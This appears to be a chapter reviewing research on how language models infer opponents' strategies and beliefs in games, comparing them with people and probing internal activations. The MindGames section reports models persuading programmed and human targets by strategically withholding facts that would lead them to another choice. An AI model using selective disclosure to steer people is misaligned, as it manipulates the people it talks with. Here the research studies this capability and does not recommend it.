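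The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the models received a complete written record of the game before each move. People saw the result of each round as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. They might also have found the patterns faster if they had been able to take notes.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues also investigated how the players chose their moves, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The starting program gave Rock, Paper and Scissors equal probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes, and AlphaEvolve favoured programs that were simple and predicted a player's moves well. For each of the four models, and for people as a group, the researchers selected the simplest program whose predictions were almost as good as the best program's.

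All five programs combine two methods. They keep a table of how well each move has paid off, and they count the opponent's moves in order to predict the next one. The main difference that the researchers point to is what the programs count:

| Player | What the program counts | Number of counts |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-OSS-120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows the opponent's last move | 9 |
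| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows the opponent's last two moves | 27 |

The researchers conclude that the three stronger models won more because they kept a more detailed model of the opponent. This makes sense for an opponent who cycles, because such an opponent plays all three moves equally often and the cycle shows up only in the nine counts, not in the three totals. People can still beat a cycling opponent by using the table of payoffs. They may learn that Scissors tends to win after the opponent has played Rock, without working out why.

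More detailed counts are a much weaker explanation for the models' success against the rules that depend on the result, because even GPT-5.1's 27 counts cover only the opponent's moves, and those alone don't show who won. The programs also differ in how they update the value of each move, which may matter more here. After each round, the programs for the language models update the value of every move, including those the player didn't choose, since the opponent's move shows what each would have earned. The program for people updates only the chosen move, so it needs more rounds to learn the same thing.

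The human and model programs are more alike than the table of counts suggests. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary of the research, reports how well three programs predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves. Gemini's own program scored 0.507, the human program 0.476 and GPT-OSS-120B's program 0.403, while guessing would score 0.333. After the researchers adjusted its settings to Gemini's play, the human program achieved about four fifths of the improvement over guessing that Gemini's own program did. The human program also describes an average of hundreds of people, some of whom may have kept track of much more than three totals.

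Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, and don't claim that a person or a language model carries out these steps. Different rules can predict the same moves, which is also the problem Ann has with Ben.

### Naming a strategy from a long record

A high win rate doesn't show that a player could name the opponent's rule. In April and July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether models could name the rule in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, the study in which a simple statistical procedure identified every player. In this fixed-history test, the models received the full list of possible strategies and a record of 100 to 1,000 rounds played by programs. Sixteen of the strategies used fixed probabilities, such as Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Three reacted to the opponent's last move, with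 one copying it, one playing the move that beats it and one playing the move that loses to it.

All seven models were worse on average at identifying the reactive players than the players with fixed probabilities, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5. The table shows how often the four main models identified a reactive player, and how often they predicted the next move correctly in a separate test that gave them the true record.

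| Model | Reactive player named, 100 rounds | Reactive player named, 1,000 rounds | Next move correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning mode | 82% | 78% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 80% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 40% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat mode | 42% | 14% | 52.5% |

The models generally did worse with longer records, even though these contained more evidence of the rule. When the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 66.0% on players with fixed probabilities and from 70.0% to 42.0% on reactive players. The longer records still fit easily within the models' input limits, but the models had more trouble using them.

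The layout of the record also affected accuracy, but not consistently. With 100 rounds arranged in a table, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 72% to 98% on players with fixed probabilities but fell from 58% to 29% on reactive players. A table may help the model count one player's moves but not compare each move with the opponent's previous one.

Reasoning made the largest difference. DeepSeek named both players correctly in 75% of games in its reasoning mode, compared with 21% in its chat mode. GPT-5 did so in 67%, but Wang and colleagues ran it at a low reasoning setting, so the study probably understates its ability.

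The models also had to continue the game for 1,000 rounds, this time building on their own earlier output. They followed a player's rule more closely when they had named the player correctly. DeepSeek's reasoning mode then tried more complicated rules, such as playing the move the opponent had not used in the last two rounds. It still usually named the right player, but it made more mistakes following the rule.

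In a final test, Wang and colleagues removed the game and asked models to continue a sequence of the letters A, B and C. Most models made good use of the context when the next letter depended on the previous one to four letters, but their performance dropped sharply when it depended on the previous eight. Giving them the exact rule and its probabilities didn't reliably help, so failing to discover the rule can't have been the whole problem.

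### Writing the rule as a program

One way around this problem is to have the language model write the rule as a computer program. An ordinary computer can check the program against a long record and run it without losing track of the current step. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a system, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light before crossing, so an observer can often predict it without working out what a person wants or believes.

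ROTE gives a language model a short record of someone's movements and prompts it to write about 30 Python programs that could have produced them. It replaces programs that crash or predict almost nothing correctly, then weights the resulting set using Bayes' rule. Each program's starting weight is the probability that the language model assigned to its text, which tends to favour short programs. For every recorded action, ROTE multiplies the program's weight by a high probability if the program predicted the action and a low one if it didn't. It then predicts the next action by combining the programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

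Suppose there are six possible actions, and ROTE gives the one a program predicts a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. Each additional correct prediction then multiplies the likelihood of the observed actions by 45. If one program predicted 18 of 20 actions correctly and another predicted 15, the observed actions are about 91,000 times as likely under the first. The prior therefore matters mainly when two programs fit about equally well, as cycling and copying do for Ben.

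Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of player. The first was a set of ten programs that moved around a small grid, for example by patrolling the walls or collecting blue blocks. The second was a group of ten people who acted out their own interpretation of ten such scripts without seeing the code. The third was language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. The table shows the best accuracy each method achieved with any of three small language models. On the grid, the methods had to predict about ten moves ahead, while in the house they had to predict only which tool the agent would use next.

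| Players | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs on the grid | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| People on the grid | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Language-model agents in the house | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Guessing among the six possible actions on the grid would be right 16.7% of the time, and the language models did no better when asked directly to predict people's actions. ROTE nearly doubled their accuracy but was still wrong about two thirds of the time. All three models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters, and are now old, so the advantage of writing programs is more informative than the scores.

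Jha and colleagues say that ROTE predicted people's moves as well as other people could, based on a comparison with 25 observers who watched recorded play and predicted the next five moves. The observers had seen three extra examples of each player's behaviour, which makes ROTE's result more impressive. Their average scores were similar, but ROTE was better at predicting repetitive movements, such as going up until blocked and then down, while the observers were better when there was a goal to infer, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

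After observing a scripted player for 20 steps, ROTE could also predict the same player's moves on a different grid, using the programs it had already written. It was less accurate than on the original grid but more accurate than the other methods. The language models failed a larger version of this test in the economic games.

However, Jha and colleagues scored only the predicted actions, so a program could get a high weight without containing the player's real rule. In one of their examples, the language model described a player on patrol as exploring at random. Its description was right that the player ignored the blocks, which would help with prediction, but it missed the purpose of the movements.

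### Running experiments on an unknown player

ROTE can use only the moves it is given. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) also lets language models run experiments, much as Ann can play for a tie to find out what Ben will do. The hidden players are 75 programs, some more than 400 lines long, that language models wrote for competitions in five games, including poker, a snake game and battles between robots. None of these programs imitates a human player.

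The model being tested has five rounds to reconstruct a hidden program. In each round, it sees recordings of the program playing 20 opponents. It can also write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, and see how the program responds to them. The model can't put the program directly into a chosen position, so it has to design a probe whose play will lead there. At the end of each round, the model submits a working copy of the program.

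In the snake game, GPT-5 suspected that the hidden program moved towards the nearest food. It wrote a probe that chose its own safe moves in a fixed order, to make differences in the hidden program's behaviour easier to see. When the program moved up where a simple food-seeking rule would have moved it left, GPT-5 looked for a position in which both moves led closer to the food. It concluded that the program ruled out unsafe moves, approached the nearest food, and broke ties by moving vertically.

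To score a copy, Rahmani and colleagues run it on new recordings and measure how far its actions are from the original's. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a smaller error than folding. The result is a distance between 0 and 1, which they compare with the distance for a simple starting program:

recovery = 1 − (best distance / starting distance)

If the starting program has a distance of 0.50 and the model's best copy has a distance of 0.15, the recovery is 70%. Across twelve models, average recovery ranged from 33.8% for GPT-OSS-120B to 71.9% for GPT-5. No model produced an almost perfect copy of more than 7 of the 75 programs. The score is generous because it uses the best of the five rounds, and models sometimes made a good copy worse when they revised it.

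Programs that played better weren't noticeably harder to copy, which makes sense because a strong program can follow a simple rule and a weak one can have many odd exceptions. Models could write better strategies against a program when they had a copy of it, and the weaker models benefited most.

Running experiments helped only a little. The table shows the average distance from the hidden program with and without probes, so lower numbers are better.

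| Model | With probes | Recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most. Some of that gain came from poker, where its results without probes varied so much that a few very bad copies may account for the difference. Gemma 4 31B, the fourth model in this comparison, gained almost nothing on average.

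One likely reason is that the recordings already contained varied games. Ann can't distinguish Ben's possible rules while she keeps winning, but someone who watched Ben play 20 different people would see him win and tie as well as lose, and could work out the rule without an experiment. Probes should help most when ordinary play rarely produces a situation that reveals the rule, as with the chess player who will never sacrifice the queen.

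Rahmani and colleagues also tried a reduced version of ROTE, in which the model wrote five candidate programs after a single round of recordings and kept the one that fitted best. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this method, compared with 0.16 when it could keep revising its program as new recordings arrived. The full version of ROTE normally uses 30 candidates and combines their predictions, but the result still suggests that correcting a guess after seeing where it fails is more useful than choosing among a few first attempts.

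The hidden programs in RevengeBench stay the same however often a model probes them. Experiments on people would be harder to interpret, because a person might notice that their opponent had deliberately given up a win, guess what the opponent was testing and change their rule before the opponent could use the answer.

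## Theory-of-mind tests in live games

A player who guesses what an opponent is testing, and changes plans in time, is reasoning about what the opponent believes. Psychologists usually test this ability with a story called a false-belief test. Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes out, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who hears the story is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. A child who says "the box" has confused what is true with what Sally believes.

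Language models soon answered written versions of the test correctly, but *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which slight changes to the stories markedly lowered accuracy. One likely reason is that a simple rule, "people look for things where they last saw them", gives the right answer to the original story without any reasoning about beliefs. If the basket and the box are made of glass, Sally can see the marble in the box as she walks in and will look there, but the rule still gives the basket. The original story may also appear many times in a model's training text, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence of theory of mind.

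Moore and colleagues also object that the person or model answering is only a spectator, who never has to act on what Sally believes.

### Asking what a target believes

In MindGames, Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, each of the three policy proposals affects three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. Two of the four missing facts would win the target over to the persuader's proposal, and the other two would push the target towards a different one.

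In an invented example, the target likes safety, speed and trust equally, and scores each proposal by adding a point for every improvement and subtracting one for every decline. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| Proposal | At the start | After the two useful facts | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader should reveal that A speeds up development and that C makes things less safe, but withhold that B speeds up development and raises public trust. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B. Revealing only that A speeds up development isn't enough, because A and C then tie and the target stays with C.

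The target in the 2025 study was a program. It answered truthfully when someone asked what it knew or liked, but it volunteered nothing. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with this probability:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then picking both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% and asked whether persuaders could beat it.

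Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people, who played up to five games each. When the target's knowledge and values were hidden, people won 29% of their games. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 11 percentage points lower and was not clearly better than chance. When the same information was shown on the screen, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won only 22%. Individual results varied widely, with some people never persuading the target and others succeeding every time. The researchers suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions.

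In the hidden version, o1-preview mostly failed because it didn't ask questions. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of their games, while none of the five language models did so in more than 23%. Moore and colleagues then tried several changes to the task, with 20 games for each. Advising o1-preview to ask questions didn't help much. It won 60% of games after reading a transcript of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing at every turn.

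So o1-preview could use the target's answers once it had them. Failing to ask is a serious weakness in a player, but it differs from failing to infer. This game requires little inference because the program states its beliefs on request. The changes got GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to ask more questions, but they still didn't win more often, so their problem was more basic.

OpenAI's later o3 did no better, winning 6% of games in the hidden version and 65% in the visible one. GPT-5 has since done well on a related test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave six models and a group of people 600 tasks in which they had to make a character believe something by moving objects and directing characters. To make Sally believe that the marble is still in the basket, for example, a player could send her out before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded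 in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human group, though its performance was less robust when the context changed.

### Predicting before choosing

A persuader can ask questions, but in many games a player can learn about an opponent's plans only from their moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026) reports on two such games, played by 251 people and by language models in 2,099 runs. The models played between August and October 2025.

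In the Inspection Game, each person or model played the employee for 150 rounds, and a program played the employer. The employee earned 50 for working during an inspection or shirking without one, and nothing otherwise, so choosing by coin flip would earn an average of 25 per round. The researchers also tested three of the models with a prompt that asked them to predict the employer's action before each choice. The table shows the average payoff per round.

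| Player | Choice only | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

Asking for a prediction raised GPT-4.1's payoff by half, to about the human level. GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway, matched people without the extra prompt. (The small differences between people, GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant.)

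But better predictions explain only part of the improvement. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's action correctly more often than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. An employee who always makes the best reply to its prediction earns 50 times the fraction of its predictions that are correct. By that formula, DeepSeek's 25.1 means about half its predictions were right, and Gemini's 22.4 means about 45% were.

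Most of the gain probably came from the models no longer shirking in almost every round. Without the prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1% of the rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, so an employer that learned from their play could repeatedly catch them shirking. Even a model that predicts at random would be harder to exploit. With the prompt, the two models worked in 40% and 47% of the rounds.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the model made the final choice. One passage describes a model that predicts and then chooses, but in another, the prediction was "used to select the corresponding rational choice". If a program did the selecting, it would have prevented the error Llama-2 made when it predicted Rock but didn't play Paper.

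### Opponents that reason to a set depth

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that used level-k reasoning, which means reasoning about another player to a given depth. A level 0 program doesn't think about its opponent and tends to repeat its own usual moves. A level 1 program expects to face a level 0 player, and a level 2 program can expect to face a level 1 player. Suppose that both sides have mostly played Rock so far:

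| Program | What it expects from the player | What it plays | What beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Nothing in particular | Rock | Paper |
| Level 1 | Rock again | Paper | Scissors |
| Level 2 | Paper, to beat its usual Rock | Scissors | Rock |

To win, a player has to reason exactly one step further than the program. A player who mistakes a level 0 program for a level 1 program reasons too far, plays Scissors and loses to Rock.

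People played 40 rounds against each of the three programs, while each run of a language model played 40 rounds against just one. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. Its average score per round rose by about 0.06 points with each extra level, while the human average fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. When DeepSeek was asked to predict first, its decline halved but its overall score didn't change significantly, so the large benefit from the Inspection Game did not carry over.

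As in the other rock-paper-scissors studies, the model had a written record of earlier rounds that people lacked, though here it covered only the last ten. People also had just three seconds per move. Still, GPT-5 did best against the deepest program, which a good memory alone doesn't explain.

### How to fit a model of reasoning to choices

To find out how the players made their choices, the researchers compared several cognitive models, which are formulas that turn the history of a game into a probability for the next choice. For the Inspection Game, they considered four kinds of employee. One has a fixed chance of working and learns nothing. Another repeats whatever has paid off. A third keeps track of how often the employer inspects. The most sophisticated also considers how the employer will react to the employee's own choices, and its formula is:

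new P = old P + η × (employer's action − old P) + κ × (employee's action − employer's expectation)

P is the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect. The employer's action is 1 for not inspecting and 0 for inspecting, and the employee's action is 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The learning rate η controls how quickly the employee learns from the employer's actions, and κ is the weight on the employer's reaction. When κ is zero, the employee tracks only inspections.

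Suppose P is 0.50, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. The employee works, and the employer inspects. An employee who only tracks inspections lowers P by 0.15, to 0.35. A more sophisticated employee also considers what the employer has just seen, and reasons that a pleasantly surprised employer will relax a little. If the employer had expected only a 20% chance of work, the last term adds 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, and P becomes 0.43.

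A noisy-choice formula then turns P into a probability of working in the next round. With one value of the rationality parameter β, it gives 71% for the employee who only tracks inspections and 60% for the other. If the real player works, that slightly favours the simpler account, while shirking favours the other. The researchers fitted the formulas to whole games by estimating which values of η, κ and β best explained each player's choices. They then compared how well each formula would predict choices left out of the fitting, so that more flexible formulas didn't have an automatic advantage.

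The most sophisticated formula was the best fit for both people and GPT-5. Without the prediction prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek looked most like players who repeat choices that were rewarded, and no learning formula fitted Gemini better than assuming a fixed chance of working. With the prompt, the most sophisticated formula was the best fit for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and the one that tracks inspections was the best fit for DeepSeek.

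These labels are easy to overinterpret. For people, the winning formula made a typical choice only about 0.6% more probable than the fixed-chance formula did, compared with about 8% for GPT-5. Gemini was labeled a sophisticated reasoner even though its predictions were worse than a coin flip.

As a tougher test, the researchers also had each winning formula play the game and compared the result with the real choices. The formula for people reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. GPT-5's formula roughly matched how often it worked and how much it earned, but switched in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself. The winning formula for DeepSeek without the prompt described it very poorly, and had it working in 66% of rounds when it had actually worked in 1%.

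For rock-paper-scissors, the researchers used a formula that estimates, round by round, which level of reasoning a player attributes to the opponent. By the end of a block of 40 rounds, GPT-5's estimated beliefs were more accurate than people's against every program. This comparison included 174 of 188 GPT-5 players but only 80 of 184 people, because it excluded players the formula classified as unable to reason deeply enough. Players who more often seemed to respond at the right level did not score reliably higher in any group, so the formula may not capture what makes players win.

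### From history to forecast to action

With programs as opponents, researchers can also ask a model what the opponent believes and check the answer. Xie and colleagues did this in October 2026 with their game of hide-and-seek. In each round, the hider and the seeker each choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the places match and loses one otherwise, and the hider's score is the reverse. Some opponents follow habits, such as repeating a choice that won. Others form beliefs about what the model will do next, which the researchers can read directly from the program.

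Xie and colleagues break each round into a chain:

history → forecast → best reply → action → payoff

The model uses the moves so far to estimate the probability that the opponent will choose the first place. A seeker should then go to the place the opponent is more likely to choose, and a hider should avoid it. The action determines the payoff and becomes part of the history for the next round. A model can go wrong at any of these steps, and the payoff alone doesn't show which one.

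In one example round, the model is the seeker and the opponent has a 62% chance of choosing the first hiding place. The table compares a very confident forecast with one much closer to that probability. The squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability.

| Forecast for the first place | Squared error | Where the model looks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
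| 95% | 0.109 | First place | +0.24 |
| 48% | 0.020 | Second place | −0.24 |

The 48% forecast is off by only 14 percentage points, but it sends the model to the wrong place because it is on the wrong side of 50%. The 95% forecast has more than five times the squared error but leads to the better move. A model could therefore win regularly with very inaccurate forecasts, or win less often even as its forecasts improve.

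This happens with real models too. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves, and it played better in both roles against an opponent that reasons to level 2. But on recorded games, the trained model's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant forecast of 50%.

A model can also choose actions that don't fit its own forecasts. Before the training, the researchers had the same model write down its prediction and the best reply to it. The reply fitted the prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions when the model was a hider, but in only 394 when it was a seeker. Another version, trained with rewards for accurate and consistent answers, almost always chose an action that fitted its forecast, but its forecasts were still less accurate than always predicting 50%.

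Writing out a prediction doesn't reliably improve play either. Against the level 2 opponent, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 more points per 50-round match as a hider when it wrote out predictions, but its gain as a seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen2.5-32B did worse with predictions against an opponent that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones, scoring 27 fewer points per match as a seeker and 32 fewer as a hider.

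### Using a belief and inferring one

The most informative tests of GPT-5.4 were fixed-history tests. In one, Xie and colleagues had the model choose an action for each of 54 decisions taken from six matches. It chose the best action in 66.7% of cases when it used its own estimate of what the opponent believed, and in 96.3% when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true belief. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so the improvement depended on the beliefs being correct.

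Using a true belief is fairly easy in this game. If the model is hiding and knows that the seeker expects it to be in the first hiding place, it should choose the second. Xie and colleagues point out that a simple rule like this would be enough. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can act on a belief, which is much easier than inferring one.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules, it computed the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions. But it struggled to infer the opponent's belief from its moves without knowing the rules or what kind of opponent it faced. In a separate test on 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's belief had an average squared error of 0.027. Always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.013.

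The constant guess of 50% was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 11 percentage points away from it, which corresponds to the error of 0.013. GPT-5.4's reports were typically off by about 16 points, and it seems to have overestimated how certain the opponents were. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before forecasting their move didn't reliably improve the forecast.

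It is unclear how much better GPT-5.4 could have done, because several kinds of opponent can produce the same ten rounds and even an ideal observer would remain uncertain. A predictor trained on other games against these programs had about a third of GPT-5.4's forecasting error when given the same moves. The moves therefore contained useful evidence, at least for an observer who already knew how such opponents tend to behave.

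Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the opponent's moves, and it also did better when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. Its error was 0.012 with this description and 0.052 without it. When they left the description out of half the training examples, the error on prompts without it was almost a third lower than after equally long training that always included it. Forecasts improved for opponents at levels 1 and 2 but got worse for level 0.

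### Fitted beliefs and reported beliefs

GPT-5 looked better than people at reading opponents in rock-paper-scissors, while the newer GPT-5.4 couldn't beat a constant guess in hide-and-seek. These results are compatible because a player can make the right move while being wrong about the opponent, as the forecast of 95% showed. The rock-paper-scissors study scored the moves and then used a formula to estimate what beliefs might lie behind them, whereas the hide-and-seek study asked for the belief and compared it with the true one.

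Researchers can fit a formula using only a player's choices, so they can study people and language models in the same way without interrupting the game with questions. The fitted formula can show that a player's choices depend on the opponent's past moves, or that a new prompt has changed that dependence. It can also rule out simple explanations. For example, if GPT-5 only repeated whatever had worked, a formula that includes the opponent's past moves should not predict its choices better than one that includes only past success.

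A formula fitted to a player's choices can't show that the player holds the beliefs in the formula. For example, the level 1 program expects the player to repeat Rock and therefore plays Paper. A player who works this out will choose Scissors, but so will one who has learned by trial and error that it works to choose whatever loses to their own usual move. The second player has no view about what the program expects, but any formula fitted to the two players' identical choices will describe them identically. With GPT-5, two formulas that update beliefs about the opponent in different ways fitted the choices equally well, and the researchers preferred one because it was simpler.

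Researchers can check a player's reported beliefs against the truth, but the player may not have used those beliefs to choose its moves. GPT-5.4 might choose good moves using something it can't express as a percentage. Xie and colleagues warn that even a prediction written immediately before a move may not have caused it. They also didn't test any people, so their results don't show whether people would beat the constant guess.

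Researchers could combine the methods by fitting a formula to GPT-5.4's choices in hide-and-seek, then comparing the beliefs estimated from those choices with the reported beliefs and the opponent's true beliefs. If the estimates were closer to the truth than the reports, GPT-5.4's choices would probably draw on more accurate information about the opponent's beliefs than it can report. Looking for beliefs in a model's internal activity would be a further check.

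### When a person replaces the program

In all of these games, the opponents whose beliefs mattered were programs. The employer in the Inspection Game was the most humanlike, because its settings came from a formula researchers had fitted to earlier human play. People played only for comparison.

The exception is Moore and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, in which people replaced the program as the target in MindGames and acted on values that the researchers had assigned to them. In the version with hidden information, o3's success rate rose from 6% to 51%, while human persuaders' rate rose from 29% to 34%. Moore and colleagues also found that the program, given the same messages, would have accepted the persuader's proposal in only 2% of the games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

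This is partly because people were more helpful than the program. Some mentioned what they cared about without being asked, so persuaders had less to find out. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still persuaded more than half of its targets. People may also have sided with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good, whereas the program always kept its original choice in a tie.

People almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so they were not simply easier to fool. These numbers are rough because Moore and colleagues had to exclude 182 of 413 games in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. That left between 35 and 62 games in each condition.

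The human targets also had no reason to hide anything, since they earned a bonus for finding the best proposal and the persuader's facts could help them find it. An opponent in a competitive game does better by keeping quiet or lying.

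## Inferring hidden cards, words and pieces

A card player's bets depend on her card, so they can reveal something about it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026) tests how well three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, use this evidence. Anyone can download and run these models, so the researchers could record their internal activity during play as well as read their answers. A model may answer badly when asked about an opponent's card even though its internal activity contains enough information for a better answer.

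### Three games with something hidden

In the repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and a table of payoffs shows what each pair of choices earns. The opponent is a program that plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from up to 30 rounds of play. In another version there are no earlier rounds, and the model has to use the payoffs to work out the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own.

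Kuhn poker is a miniature form of poker with two players and three cards. The generalised version has three players, cards numbered from 1 to 20 and up to three rounds of betting. Each player gets one card, hidden from the others, and the highest card among those who haven't folded wins the pot.

In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three know which word is the secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word. In one example, the secret is "industrial revolution" and the clues are Factory, Innovation, Steam and Coal. The vaguest clue, Innovation, may come from the chameleon or from a player who is trying not to give the word away.

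All the players in the poker and Chameleon games are language models, so the evidence about cards and roles comes from how models bet and talk.

### What a bet reveals

Suppose Ann and Ben play the three-card version. Each has put one chip in the pot, Ann holds the 2, and Ben bets another chip. Ben must have the 1 or the 3. Suppose he always bets with the 3 and bluffs half the time with the 1. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

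| Ben's card | Before the bet | Chance of betting with it | After the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

Ann can pay one chip to call, and she wins the three chips in the pot if Ben is bluffing. Calling gains her ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1, or 0.33 chips, on average. If Ben bluffed with the 1 only one time in five, the chance that he held it would be 17%, and calling would lose her 0.33 chips. She should call whenever the chance of a bluff is above 25%, so the right decision depends on how often Ben bluffs.

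A low score at naming hidden cards doesn't prove poor inference. In a game with 20 cards, a player who holds the 4 knows that each opponent is equally likely to hold any of the other 19. Suppose an opponent bets 60% of the time with a card above 10 and 20% of the time with a card of 10 or lower. A bet then raises the chance that the opponent has a high card from 53% to 77%. But each high card is still only about 8% likely, so even a perfect observer would name the exact card about one time in 13.

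Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared Llama 3.1 70B with an observer that follows Bayes' rule in two-player poker. Over 1,084 stated beliefs, the model gave weak hands a probability of 17%, while Bayes' rule gave them 66%. Its belief updates were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). It reacted about as much to uninformative bets as to revealing ones.

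### What a probe can and cannot show

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each of its successive layers. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from those numbers. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + constant

The h values are the model's internal numbers, and the w values are weights that the probe learns. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The input to each probe was the model's activity just before the model chose its action. The researchers trained their probes on games whose hidden fact they knew, then tested them on other games. They also asked the model for the same fact in words, and its answer is its stated belief.

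If a probe succeeds on new games, the model's activity contains the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it to choose a move. The probe may also have done some of the inference itself. For example, if the activity recorded only the bets, a probe trained on 1,300 hands could learn that large bets usually mean high cards, even if the model had not learned this.

To check for this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor directly on the moves and payoffs of the matrix games. It estimated the opponent's chance of playing A almost as well as the probe for Llama did, so the probe's estimate is little evidence of what Llama had inferred. But the predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, while the probe did well, so Llama's own processing must have contributed to that result. They ran this check only on matrix games, so the success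 of the probes for cards and chameleons could come more from the probes' training.

### Probe readings and stated beliefs

The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts:

| Hidden fact | Possible answers | Games scored | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's chance of playing A | Any probability | 800 | Probe |
| Equilibrium of a matrix game | A probability for each player | 800 | Probe |
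| An opponent's card | 20 | 400 | Probe |
| The chameleon's identity | 4 | 230 | Probe |
| The secret word | 16 | 230 | Stated belief |

The probes also beat random guessing and always giving the most common answer. The stated beliefs were sometimes barely better than always giving the most common answer, and for the equilibrium they were worse.

This is good evidence that a model can have more information available than its answer shows, but the comparison favours the probes because they learn from many games labelled with the correct answers, while the model answers without examples. In poker, the probe can learn how these particular models bet, just as Ann would have to learn how often Ben bluffs.

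The exception involves secret words that vary too much from game to game to train an ordinary probe, so the researchers compared the model's activity with its internal representation of each candidate word. This method, which used no training on correct answers, was less accurate than the model's stated belief. The researchers attribute the result to the cruder method and may be right, but we would also expect it if the other probes owed part of their lead to training.

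The open models had to answer immediately. In a revised version of the study, the researchers also questioned GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning first. These two models' stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every test. Nobody outside the companies can probe them, but their results suggest that the open models' answers were poor partly because they couldn't reason before answering.

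### Inference in several steps

The researchers told the models that a matrix-game opponent was one of two types, and made the inference longer across three versions of the task. In the one-step version, the prompt gave each type's chance of playing A, such as 28% and 63%, and the model had to decide which type better fitted the record of play. In the two-step version, these chances also depended on whether a round was labelled red or blue. In the three-step version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to calculate how each type would play.

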